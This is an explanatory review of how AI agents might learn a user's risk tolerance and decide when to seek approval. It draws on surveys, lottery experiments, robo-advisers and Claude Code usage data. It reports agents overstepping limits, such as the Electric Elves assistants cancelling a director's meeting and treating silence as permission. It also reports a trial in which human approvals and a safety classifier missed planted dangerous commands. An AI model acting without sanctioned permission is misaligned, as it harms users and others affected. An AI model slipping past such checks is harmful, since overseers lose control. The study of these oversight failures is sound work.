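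Dizon and colleagues suggest that people have a general tendency to trust machines, but they did not measure trust, and they call their result on risk inconclusive. Counting messages doesn't show whether use was careful or careless. People can also hand over a task without giving up the right to approve it. The students had to delete the record whether they used chat or menus, so their choice is weak evidence of whether they would want an agent to ask before deleting something on its own initiative.

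Pochampally and colleagues' study of 20 students suggests that risk tolerance depends on the task. Each student had an agent email a professor, find a payment deadline, compare internships, plan a schedule and check an assignment before submission. On a five-point scale, the wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. Trust averaged 3.10 for the email and at least 3.80 for the rest. The researchers conclude that people decide how much to trust the agent task by task, rather than having one level of trust in it.

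However, students differed widely around these averages. On the four tasks other than the email, the standard deviation of the wish for approval was between 1.3 and 1.5 points, which is large for a five-point scale. The variance between students doing the same task averaged about 1.7, compared with 0.7 between the task averages. Stable personal differences could account for much of this variation, but these figures can't show whether the same students wanted approval every time.

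The students' regret is also poor evidence of low risk tolerance, because it was mainly about the missing authorisation. In the scheduling task, which was low-stakes and easy to reverse, eight of the 20 were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder, and one complained that it had not mentioned this. A more risk-tolerant student might have objected just as much.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They found evidence that willingness to grant permission varies both between people and with circumstances. Among respondents, 22% refused blanket permission and preferred to decide each time, while 21% approved requests by default. Most (82%) were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% were more careful at work than on personal projects.

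Sixty-two percent of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never grant it full administrator rights, but only 23% would never let it delete files. The survey asked people which conditions made them more or less willing, so it was almost bound to find that conditions matter. It also relied on self-reports, and the published results give only totals, which can't show how consistent each person was.

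Differences in design explain much of the apparent conflict. Dizon and colleagues measured how much people used an assistant, and compared the variation between people with the variation between tasks. Pochampally and colleagues measured how much people wanted to be asked for approval, and mainly compared task averages. All the operations in the first study stayed inside a program built for the experiment, whereas the second included an email that went to someone else and could not be recalled. Without the email, the average wish for approval hardly varies between tasks in the second study either.

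People may each have a habitual level of deference for ordinary actions, while most want to be asked about a few kinds of action, such as sending messages to outsiders. This is consistent with all three studies, but the evidence for it is thin. Two of the studies used small groups of students in artificial settings, and none followed the same people's decisions over weeks or months. A better test would have the same users delegate many kinds of real action over several months, and would record each time whether they wanted to be asked.

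### One number, one per domain, or both

An agent's model of its user could contain a single number for risk tolerance, a separate number for each domain (such as purchases, messages and files), or a general level with a deviation for each domain. The last of these can be written as:

caution = average for this kind of action + user's general level + user's deviation for this kind of action

All three models need the first term, since even bold users may want to see an email before it goes out. The models differ in how they represent the user.

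Frey, Duncan and Weber compared models of risk tolerance on their questionnaire data. A single factor explained 19% of the variation and fitted badly. Five correlated domain factors explained 38%, and a general factor with five domain factors explained 43%. These results are strong evidence against using one number for a person's risk tolerance. There is less reason to add a general factor to the domain factors if the aim is only to describe people whose answers in every domain are already available. But an agent rarely has such complete data, and a general factor lets it guess a user's risk tolerance in a domain it hasn't seen.

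That guess will be rough. If every pair of domains correlates at 0.32, knowing a user's exact tolerance in one domain explains about 10% of the variation in another. Knowing it in four domains explains 21% of the variation in a fifth, and adding more domains can't raise that above 32%. Nobody has yet measured the domains that matter for an agent in this way, so we don't know whether they are more or less closely related than ethics and skydiving.

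The amount of data needed depends on how noisy each observation is. Under a standard formula for combining comparable measurements, an agent needs 4(1 − r)/r observations of reliability r to reach an overall reliability of 0.8. With the average reliabilities from Bagaïni and colleagues, that is three self-descriptions or 12 tasks. A single estimate of Ingrid's risk tolerance would then take three answers or 12 observed decisions, and separate estimates for six domains would take 18 answers or 72 decisions. The figures for observed decisions are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the decisions all measure the same thing. Reliable answers can also be irrelevant, as when a user describes their attitude to investing and the agent applies it to emails.

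Modeling a person's risk tolerance as a general level with deviations in each domain requires less data from that person but more from other users. An agent that has seen only Paul's purchases can't tell whether he is cautious in general or only with money. To estimate how well risk tolerance in one domain predicts risk tolerance in another, the developer needs a sizeable group of users with records in at least two domains.

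Suppose Paul is one standard deviation more cautious than average about fares but one less cautious about emails, and the assistant has seen 40 of his decisions about fares. As with the average task, a quarter of the variation in single decisions reflects real differences in caution and the rest is noise. Caution in the two domains correlates at 0.32. Each model starts by assuming that Paul is average. The correct estimate for emails is −1, and the table shows what each model would estimate if his decisions on average reflected his true caution.

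| Email decisions seen | One number | Separate number for emails | General level plus deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.93 | 0 | +0.30 |
| 2 | +0.84 | −0.40 | −0.19 |
| 12 | +0.51 | −0.80 | −0.72 |

With the single number, Paul would get needless questions about emails for a long time. For someone with the opposite pattern, relaxed about fares and strict about emails, it would produce false allows instead. The separate number does slightly better than the combined model here because Paul is unusual. For a user who is equally cautious about both, the combined model would be closer to the truth at every stage. After two email decisions, its estimate would be 0.56 and the separate number would be 0.40, when the correct answer is +1. Because the correlation is positive, such users are more common than users like Paul.

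Some parts of the combined model may also go out of date sooner than others. In the study by Frey and colleagues, the domain factors were substantially less stable over six months than R. If the same holds for delegated actions, an agent should revise its view of how Paul feels about emails more quickly than its view of how cautious he is in general.

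## Learning risk tolerance by asking questions

Asking Paul is the most direct way to find out whether he is as cautious about emails as he is about fares. The agent could ask him to rate his own risk tolerance, choose between safe and risky options, say what it should do in a situation it expects to face, or write a rule for it to follow.

### Rating oneself from 0 to 10

In the quickest question, which takes a few seconds, people rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 (not at all willing) to 10 (very willing). The German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey, includes this question. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Individual Risk Attitudes*, analysed the answers of about 22,000 adults. The most common answer was 5, and about 7% chose 0.

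A user's rating of their own risk tolerance from 0 to 10 has no units. If Ingrid says 7 and Paul says 3, the agent learns that she considers herself bolder, assuming they use the scale in the same way. It doesn't learn whether to buy either of them a $300 ticket when it is 98% sure they want it. To connect ratings to actions, Clatterbuck and colleagues propose five broad classes, each tied to typical behaviour. An assistant would get a traveller who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, one who answers 4 to 6 three hours before, and one who answers 9 or 10 one hour before. It could then adjust to the user's behaviour in each domain separately. However, the user's answer only selects the class, and the developer still decides what each class permits.

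### Price lists of safe and risky options

In a price list, a person makes a series of choices between a safe option and a risky one that gradually improves. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, offered a safe lottery that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize was the same for both lotteries and rose in equal steps from 10% in the first of ten rows to 100% in the last. The experimenters then picked one row at random and paid out the lottery the participant had chosen there.

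In row 4, the safe lottery is worth $1.76 on average and the risky one $1.60. In row 5, the safe one is worth $1.80 and the risky one about $1.98. Someone who goes by averages therefore makes four safe choices and switches to the risky lottery in row 5. Suppose Ingrid does this and Paul switches in row 7. In row 6, Paul turns down a lottery worth $2.35 on average for one worth $1.84, so he gives up $0.51 on average to avoid the risk of getting only ten cents.

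To turn the switching row into a measure of risk aversion, Holt and Laury assume that the utility of x dollars is x^(1−r)/(1−r). When r is 0, utility rises in a straight line, and it curves more as r increases. The two lotteries in row 6 are equally attractive when r is about 0.41, and those in row 7 when r is about 0.68, so Paul's r lies between these values. Someone with r = 0.5, which is in that range, would value a 50% chance of $100 at only $25.

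The table shows what each switching row implies and how participants chose, first with the original prizes and then with prizes 20 times as large.

| Safe choices | First risky choice | Implied r | Small real prizes | 20× prizes, hypothetical | 20× prizes, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Row 1 or 2 | Below −0.95 | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | Row 3 | −0.95 to −0.49 | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | Row 4 | −0.49 to −0.15 | 6% | 8% | 4% |
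| 4 | Row 5 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 29% | 13% |
| 5 | Row 6 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 16% | 19% |
| 6 | Row 7 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 | Row 8 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | 9% | 22% |
| 8 | Row 9 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3% | 3% | 11% |
| 9–10 | Row 10 or never | Above 1.37 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

A list like this takes some concentration. On their first attempt, 28 of 212 participants switched back to the safe lottery after choosing the risky one. An agent could ask fewer questions by starting in the middle and moving up or down after each answer, which would find the switching row in at most four choices. But one mistaken answer would send the search in the wrong direction, whereas a full list shows when someone's choices are inconsistent.

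An agent that knew r exactly would still know little about when to ask. Suppose Ingrid has a travel budget of $1,000, and losing $50 of it would be 50 times as bad for her as answering a question. If r is 0, losing $500 is ten times as bad as losing $50, and the agent should act alone only if it is more than 99.80% sure the action is right. If r is 0.5 and applies to what remains of the budget, losing $500 is 11.6 times as bad, and the threshold rises to 99.83%. But if questions bothered her five times as much, which her lottery choices can't reveal, the threshold would fall to about 99%.

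A more useful list for delegated actions would ask users to weigh mistakes against questions. The agent could offer to ask before each of 1,000 similar purchases, or to ask about none of them and get a certain number wrong. Ingrid would be indifferent at 20 mistakes, which means she finds 1,000 questions as bad as 20 unwanted purchases, so her c/L is 2%. Paul would be indifferent at two mistakes. This method measures the upper threshold directly, but 1,000 purchases are hard to imagine, and Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that people judge probabilities poorly. A developer would have to check whether the answers predict what users later approve.

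### Realistic scenarios

Clatterbuck and colleagues also describe a choice that a travel assistant could offer. A trip with a long layover has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16. A trip with a short layover has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of taking 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so a traveller who cares only about total time and picks the long layover is avoiding risk. One such choice is easy to make, but it shows only whether the traveller dislikes risk. To estimate how much, the agent has to combine several answers in a statistical model. *A Robo-Advisor System* (2024) uses similar pairwise comparisons with investors.

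Scenarios can also include the delegation itself, which lotteries leave out. If the assistant asks Paul, "Would you want me to buy this $300 nonrefundable fare without checking with you?", his answer reflects everything that a click on "allow" would. His answer is therefore a good guide to what he would allow for similar fares, but the assistant can't tell how much his risk tolerance influenced it.

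Changing one detail at a time helps show why a user refuses. If Paul says no to the $300 fare but yes to the same fare with free cancellation, he was probably worried about losing the money. If he still says no, he may want to approve every payment. The drawback is that this takes many questions, since three details with two versions each already make eight scenarios.

### Standing instructions

Ingrid could instead write, "Buy train tickets under $200 without asking, but show me every email before it goes to a client." This takes little time to type, though she has to think of the cases that matter. Her instruction also gives the assistant authority to act, which a rating or a lottery choice does not.

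The assistant can also learn something about her risk tolerance from the instruction. At her $200 limit, the expected loss from an unwanted ticket should about equal the burden of a question. If she thinks the assistant gets one ticket in 100 wrong and that a wrong ticket would waste the full $200, the limit implies that a question is as bad for her as losing $2. If she thinks it gets one in 20 wrong, the same limit implies $10. The assistant therefore needs to know how accurate she thinks it is before it can apply her limit to anything else.

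Rules stated in plain words also leave gaps. For example, it's unclear from Ingrid's rule whether two $150 tickets for a return journey are within the limit. The assistant could check by asking about a borderline case like this one, "So I'd buy both of these without asking?" A cautious rule can also mean that someone hasn't decided yet. The participants in Yan's experiment who set their own rules mostly chose "ask", which postpones the decision until there is a real action to judge.

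With a language model, the user's description of themselves, such as "cautious", can go straight into the prompt. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that the agent then ask follow-up questions, such as whether the user would like a longer layover given their preference for lower risk. This is easy to build, but how much the word "cautious" changes the agent's behaviour is left to the model.

### Real and hypothetical stakes

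Many of these questions are about imaginary situations, and people may not know what they would do in real ones. Holt and Laury tested this by raising the prizes to 20, 50 and 90 times the original amounts. Participants became far more cautious when the large prizes were real, but when they were hypothetical, participants chose much as they had for a few real dollars. At 90 times the original amounts, the safe lottery paid $180 or $144 and the risky one $346.50 or $9. The 18 people who chose between these lotteries made an average of 5.3 safe choices with hypothetical money and 7.2 with real money. Of the 93 people who saw both versions at 20 times the original prizes, 44 were more cautious with real money and seven were less cautious.

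Most participants had made choices about small prizes before the large real ones, and critics argued that this order could have biased the results. In a follow-up also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2005) gave each person only one level of payment and still found that larger real prizes made people more cautious. Other experimenters have found little difference between paid and unpaid answers in most tasks they tried, so the difference may depend on the task or the size of the stakes.

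If people misjudge permissions in the same way, Paul might tell the assistant during setup that it can buy any fare up to $500, then object when it spends $480. The assistant should therefore rely less on hypothetical permission as the amounts grow. The parallel isn't exact, because these lotteries offered only gains, whereas an unwanted ticket is a loss. An approval prompt avoids the problem because clicking "allow" spends Paul's money.

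### Whether self-ratings suit delegated actions

Dohmen and colleagues checked the 0–10 rating against choices with real money. A separate, representative sample of 450 German adults rated themselves and, more than 20 minutes later, chose between a 50% chance of €300 and a series of guaranteed amounts. One in seven participants received the outcome of their choice. People who had rated themselves more willing to take risks wanted larger guaranteed amounts before giving up the gamble, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, height and many other characteristics.

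The relationship could still be weak. In a sample of 450, a correlation of 0.12 is significant at the 1% level, so this result needn't conflict with the average correlation of 0.06 that Frey and colleagues found between self-descriptions and tasks. In the main survey, the general rating was the best all-round predictor of holding shares, smoking, playing sports and being self-employed, but for each one, a rating of risk-taking in that area of life was a better predictor. For example, willingness to take risks with health was the best predictor of smoking.

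Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude from this and related research that people's general self-ratings and actual behaviour are better guides for an AI agent than their choices between hypothetical lotteries, and they advise developers not to rely on the lotteries. That advice seems right for delegated actions, because lottery answers vary with the method and would barely move the threshold.

The case for general self-ratings is weaker. Dohmen and colleagues did not test whether they predict delegation, and they don't cover how much someone minds being interrupted. Ratings for specific areas predicted behaviour better in those areas, so "How willing are you to let me send emails you haven't read?" is probably a better question than one about risk in general.

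Scenarios also avoid some objections to lotteries. If developers ask for hypothetical choices, Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend questions that are specific to a domain, avoid fine distinctions and resemble real decisions. A question about a draft already in the user's outbox fits these criteria well. To compare the methods, researchers could collect general ratings, specific ratings and scenario answers from the same users, then see which best predicts what they approve over the following months.

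### Choosing the next question

Users will put up with only a few questions, so the agent needs to choose them carefully. It could ask the question expected to most reduce its uncertainty about the user, measured in bits, or the one expected to most improve its later decisions.

Suppose the assistant books fares and hotels for a new client, Sofia. As in the earlier examples, a wanted booking is worth 10, a question is a loss of 1, and the assistant is 99% sure that Sofia wants each booking. It doesn't know whether her loss from an unwanted booking would be 50, like Ingrid's, or 500, like Paul's. It considers the two equally likely for fares, but is 90% sure that the loss is 50 for hotels.

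Booking a fare without asking is therefore worth 9.4 if the loss is 50 and 4.9 if it is 500, an average of 7.15. Asking first is worth 8.9 either way, so an assistant that learns nothing more should ask Sofia about every fare. One question that revealed her risk tolerance would raise the average value from 8.9 to 9.15, a gain of 0.25 per fare. For hotels, the assistant would otherwise book without asking, which is worth 8.95. Learning her risk tolerance would raise this to 9.35, a gain of 0.40 per room.

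| Booking | Chance that the loss is 50 | Information if answers are always right | Gain per booking | Information if answers are right 80% of the time | Gain per booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | 50% | 1.00 bits | 0.25 | 0.28 bits | 0 |
| Hotel | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.40 | 0.10 bits | 0.23 |

The answer about hotels is worth more per booking than the answer about fares, even though an agent that maximised information would ask about fares. Knowing the answer about hotels could stop the assistant from booking rooms without checking first when the user stands to lose 500, while a mistaken belief about fares only leads to needless questions.

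If Sofia's answers are right 80% of the time, the question about fares becomes worthless on its own. If she said she was relaxed about fares, the assistant would be 80% sure that the loss was 50, but it needs to be 89% sure to book without asking, so it would keep asking about every fare whatever she said.

The number of future bookings also matters. A question with a reliable answer is worth asking if the assistant will use the answer for at least three hotel rooms or four fares. If Sofia flies every week and stays in a hotel once a year, the assistant should ask about fares after all.

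However, an agent that considers only the next answer can give up on asking too soon. Two answers indicating that Sofia is relaxed about fares would make the assistant 94% sure that she is, which is enough to change its behaviour, though neither answer would be enough alone. The gain would be only about 0.08 per fare, so it would take 25 fares to make up for the trouble of asking both questions. The 94% figure also requires the errors in the two answers to be independent, and two similarly worded questions are likely to mislead the assistant in the same way.

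Unlike the agent that Dong and colleagues tested, Sofia's assistant doesn't know in advance how much each outcome is worth. It has to start with a range of plausible losses, and it will ask poor questions if that range is poor. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that an algorithm can choose informative comparisons based on earlier answers, and that data from other people can provide a starting point.

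### Suitability questionnaires and financial advisers

Financial advisers have long faced a similar problem. They use suitability questionnaires about clients' finances, goals and attitude to losses to decide which investments to recommend. Robo-advisers, which manage investments automatically, have adopted the same method. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) describes how the robo-adviser Wealthfront asked clients how they would react to a large market fall and whether they cared more about gains or about avoiding losses. Wealthfront combined the answers with facts such as years until retirement.

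Measured risk tolerance can depend heavily on the questionnaire. Alsabah and colleagues cite an experiment that gave the same investors six standard questionnaires and found low correlations between the results. In 2017 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed that robo-advisers resolve inconsistent answers by asking further questions or contacting the client.

Advisers may also make little use of what clients tell them. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) studied more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and their 800,000 clients. The average share of a portfolio held in risky assets rose with the client's stated risk tolerance, from 40% for the least tolerant to 80% for the most tolerant. But risk tolerance, age, income, financial knowledge and the other recorded attributes together explained only 12% of the variation in portfolio risk. Adding the adviser's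 identity raised this to 30%.

Foerster and colleagues tested whether clients and advisers were simply well matched by looking at clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved away from the old adviser's usual mix and towards the new one's. This would not be expected if clients had picked advisers who thought as they did, or if advisers had learned things in conversation that the records left out. Advisers' own investments also strongly predicted those of their clients. Their 2014 working paper suggests that advisers project their own preferences and beliefs onto clients.

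A language model could do something similar with a note that its user is cautious, if its training affects how often it asks more than the note does. A developer could test for this by giving several models the same user profiles and tasks. The questionnaire has little effect if decisions to act or ask vary much more between models than between profiles.

### How often to consult the client

Alsabah and colleagues model a robo-adviser that chooses a mix of shares and safe assets every month. It can use its own estimate of the client's risk aversion or ask the client to choose the mix. They assume that choosing takes the client an hour, which at typical American pay is worth 0.08% of an average account of $37,500. In the model, the client's choices vary with mood and stress but are right on average, so the robo-adviser averages the levels of risk aversion they imply.

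In the main simulation, the robo-adviser asks the client in the first five months it spends in each of three market conditions, and acts alone after that. Within two years it does nearly as well as one that knew the client's risk aversion from the start. After five answers, the estimate for a client near the middle of the model's risk-aversion scale, which runs from 2.2 to 8.3, would typically be off by about 0.8. The paper's general formula would require about 25,000 answers for a 95% chance of finding the exact value. Five are enough because a small error in the estimate changes the portfolio only slightly.

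An AI agent's task is harder in some respects. The simulated robo-adviser has the odds of every investment, but Paul's assistant must also estimate whether he wants the ticket at all. The robo-adviser also stops asking after five answers, so it would miss a later change in the client's risk tolerance. Alsabah and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives little weight to losses while it is learning, which they consider acceptable for retirement savings but less so over a short horizon.

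*Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) models a client whose risk aversion changes and assumes that recent market returns distort what the client reports. A robo-adviser that rarely consults the client works from old information, but one that consults often gets answers that reflect the last few weeks' returns, which are more erratic than an average over a longer period. If returns didn't distort the answers, the robo-adviser should consult the client at every opportunity. If the client's own circumstances never changed their risk aversion, one consultation at the start would be enough.

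The researchers' approximate formula gives an average error in estimated risk tolerance of about 18% with monthly consultations, 12% with one every four months and 18% with one a year, assuming market volatility of 20% a year and their illustrative values for the client. Wealthfront similarly limited clients to one change of risk score a month and encouraged those who attempted more than three in a year to try another investment manager.

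An unwanted purchase could distort a user's answers much as a market fall does. If the assistant asks Paul about his preferences the day after it buys the $300 ticket, he may ask to approve every purchase himself, even bus fares. The assistant could ask again a few weeks later. Until then it should do as he says, even if it suspects he is overreacting, because he has withdrawn its permission to act alone.

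## Learning risk tolerance by watching what users approve and correct

An agent can also learn from how its user responds to its everyday work. If Paul denies three fares and cancels a fourth, the assistant has evidence about him without using a questionnaire, but it still has to interpret that evidence.

### What each signal can mean

| Signal | What it could show about risk tolerance | What else could explain it |
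|---|---|---|
| Approval | The user accepts the risk | Trust in the agent, a deadline, an unread prompt |
| Denial | The risk is too high | The wrong item, a missing detail, an objection to the whole approach |
| Edit | The original was not safe enough to send | Taste, or a preference the user formed on seeing the draft |
| Undo | The agent should have asked | A change of plan |
| Interruption | The agent is going too far | The agent is stuck, or the user has thought of something else |
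| Standing allow-rule | The user accepts the risk of all such actions | Annoyance at prompts, or a rule broader than the user realises |
| Silence | The user is content | The user is away, hasn't noticed, or sees no point in objecting |

Edits are good evidence of attention, since people rarely correct a draft they haven't read. Undos are of limited use because users can undo only some actions. Paul can restore a file from the Trash but can't recall an email, so the record will contain the fewest undos for the most harmful actions.

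Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, asked professional designers why they had stepped in or stayed out while an agent worked on the same canvas. In the main study, 12 designers made 255 requests. They let the agent work alone for at least part of the time in 69% of them, edited alongside it in 34% and stopped it in 7%. Designers tended to ignore the agent when their own work needed full concentration. When they didn't yet know what it could do, they watched without stepping in, even if they saw a reason to. Some of their edits expressed preferences they had discovered only by looking at the half-finished design. Stopping the agent could mean they thought it incapable of the task or didn't know how to correct it.

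In an earlier study with ten designers, the agent sometimes misread or reversed their edits, and the designers who experienced this avoided intervening while it worked. An agent that took their silence for satisfaction would have been wrong.

The same person's signals can also seem to conflict. The Decoder reported on a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%. They may have stopped checking each step in advance and started watching for trouble instead, which would be a change in how they supervise rather than in how much risk they accept.

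### Electric Elves

Researchers at the University of Southern California let software assistants help manage their calendars and learned what can go wrong when an agent copies past choices. Members of the group began using the assistants, each called Friday, in 2000 as part of a project named Electric Elves. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how Friday could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a presentation and order lunch. Friday estimated its user's location partly from GPS devices attached to handheld computers.

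In the first version, whenever Friday faced a decision, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do. It also asked whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. Friday learned two decision trees, which are sets of branching rules, from the answers, and used one to choose the action and the other to decide whether to take it without asking.

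Early tests went well. But when Friday had learned to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room not knowing whether to start. The researchers therefore added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided by itself. Once the system was running around the clock, it made some serious mistakes:

- One Friday cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
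- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, after a few misleading examples and another missed deadline.

The trees had learned what users usually chose, but not how bad it would be to get a particular case wrong. A chat with a colleague and a meeting with the director can look similar when each is recorded as a dozen facts, and a method that only predicts the user's choice counts a mistake about either one equally. Scerri and colleagues thought the trees might eventually have learned all the exceptions, but only from a very large amount of data. The time limit also meant that the system treated a user's silence as permission. Friday made the 50 delays by correctly applying a rule it had learned from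 its user, but they inconvenienced the other people at the meeting, whose views were not in its data.

The researchers replaced the trees with a planner that compared whole sequences of steps, such as asking, waiting, postponing the meeting and then deciding. The planner assigned explicit values to the user's attendance, keeping others waiting, changing the schedule and interrupting the user. It treated a phone message as a bigger interruption than a box on the screen. The table shows results from the researchers' simplified model for three of the possible strategies.

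| Situation | Decide alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide alone if there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 |
| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.7 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 |

The enormous losses arise because the model assumes that the harm of keeping people waiting grows exponentially. In practice, the planner often postponed a meeting briefly before asking, which gave the user more time to reply. It could postpone the same meeting at most three times. Users could also add fixed rules, for example that Friday must never move a meeting to lunchtime or must always ask in the last five minutes before a meeting.

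Between June and December 2000, the new version monitored nearly 700 meetings for ten users. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, and their agents usually made at least half of those delays without being told to. None of the four mistakes happened again, and the remaining errors were mostly questions the agents asked a few minutes too early.

This was a before-and-after comparison in a group that included the system's developers, who had changed several things at once. It is still a useful warning about learning from past choices alone. The redesign also became reliable partly because it no longer learned each user's risk tolerance. Instead, its designers supplied the costs and its users stated their own exceptions.

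The agents also changed the behaviour they were observing. Some users started arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting. An agent that inferred from this how much its user valued punctuality would have been measuring its own influence. An agent also has to record behaviour to learn from it, and users felt they had less privacy once their agents posted their location on a web page. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) includes privacy among the project's main lessons.

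### Working backwards from choices

Friday's trees copied choices without modelling the reasons for them. Inverse reinforcement learning models those reasons by finding a reward, which is a score for each outcome, that would explain the person's behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns a high score. The inverse method usually assumes that people mostly choose whatever is best on average, and that they make more mistakes when the options are close. Risk-sensitive versions estimate the reward together with a number for the person's attitude to risk, such as how much extra weight they give to the worst outcome.

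Suppose Paul gains 10 from a nonrefundable fare if he travels and loses 50 if the trip falls through, which is 10% likely. Approving the fare would gain him 9 − 5 = 4 on average, but he clicks "deny", and there are at least four possible explanations for that choice.

| Explanation | What is different about Paul | Value of approving, as he sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | He thinks the trip has a 20% chance of falling through | −2 |
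| Goal | The fare is worth only 5 to him | −0.5 |
| Risk attitude | He squares the probability of the good outcome, as in the earlier example of risk aversion | −1.4 |
| Mistake | Nothing, but he clicked the wrong button | 4 |

Depending on which explanation is right, the assistant should tell Paul the real odds, stop looking for savings he doesn't care about, be more careful with risky purchases in general, or carry on as before.

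Watching Paul respond to more fares would soon make a single mistake an unlikely explanation, but it would do little to show whether he refuses because of his beliefs or his attitude to risk. If he goes by the average outcome but thinks every chance of cancellation is double the real one, he will refuse such fares when the real chance is above 8.3%. If his beliefs are accurate and he squares the probability of the good outcome, he will refuse above 8.7%. The assistant would need a huge number of clicks to tell these two cases apart. They differ more for a purchase that could gain him 200 or lose him 50, where he would refuse above 40% and 55% respectively, but few everyday purchases offer such a large gain with such a high chance of loss.

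Unlimited data wouldn't solve this problem either. The assistant could explain Paul's entire record equally well by supposing that he chooses perfectly or that he wants the opposite of everything he chooses and gets it wrong every time. To rule out the second, absurd explanation, the assistant has to assume something about how people make mistakes. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate of risk tolerance will be wrong too. For example, the assistant might treat mistakes as random when a tired user mostly errs towards "allow".

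An agent therefore needs information from outside the record of choices. It could state the odds in the prompt to get a better idea of what Paul believes, or ask him how likely he thinks the trip is to fall through. In either case, it still wouldn't know whether he had read the prompt.

### What Claude Code's users approve

Claude Code provides the largest published record of how people respond to an agent's approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that a classifier that checks proposed actions would replace most prompts by default. To support the change, the company disclosed that users approve 97% of prompts. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and attributed this to approval fatigue.

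A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because if 97% of the commands are useful and safe, a careful user will approve 97% of them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for routine commands, but points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work.

The contrast is weaker evidence than it appears, because a plan contains many steps and users can object to any of them. A user who objects to 3% of steps, independently of each other, would object to something in 39% of 16-step plans. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for improvements. Plans are also easier to judge than commands. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file changes give users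 the most information. So the 39% shows that users are willing to say no, but not how many commands they would refuse if they read them all.

Many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that let it run some shell commands without asking. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules it considers practically equivalent, such as allowing Python, since a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

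A broad allow-rule is good evidence that a user dislikes prompts (high c), but poor evidence that they would hardly mind losing a folder (low L), so it doesn't show that half of these programmers tolerate any risk on their computers. Someone who writes "allow Python" may be thinking of the test script they run every ten minutes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with users' files and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without making its effects clear.

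### The planted-command trial

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers refused six that it had allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110, about one in ten. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to approve every few steps does not keep them safe, but stressed that the classifier would still let 11% of the commands through.

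The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop looks like approval fatigue, but the later group may have been less careful from the start, because people who click quickly also get through more prompts. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. Fatigue within the session can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because 83% of testers missed the command even when it came early.

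Part of the reason may be that the testers had nothing to lose, since they worked in an environment set up for the study, with no code or customers of their own. Someone who approves the deletion of a stranger's practice files may be careless, or may have correctly concluded that it doesn't matter. Most practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. The testers also couldn't know, as an owner would, which folder held the only copy of something. They were being paid to finish a task, so they had little reason to delay it.

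Other differences could have made the testers more careful than ordinary users. They knew that someone was evaluating them, and they hadn't spent months clicking "allow" on the same kind of prompt. It's hard to say which effects are larger, so 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often a programmer would catch the same command at work.

The catch rate also depends on how common bad actions are and how the prompt describes them. In Yan's experiment, where the rate reached 60%, more than a third of the actions went beyond the task, and the prompts described everyday consequences such as spending or deleting. Anthropic's testers were looking for one bad command, written in code, among dozens of harmless ones.

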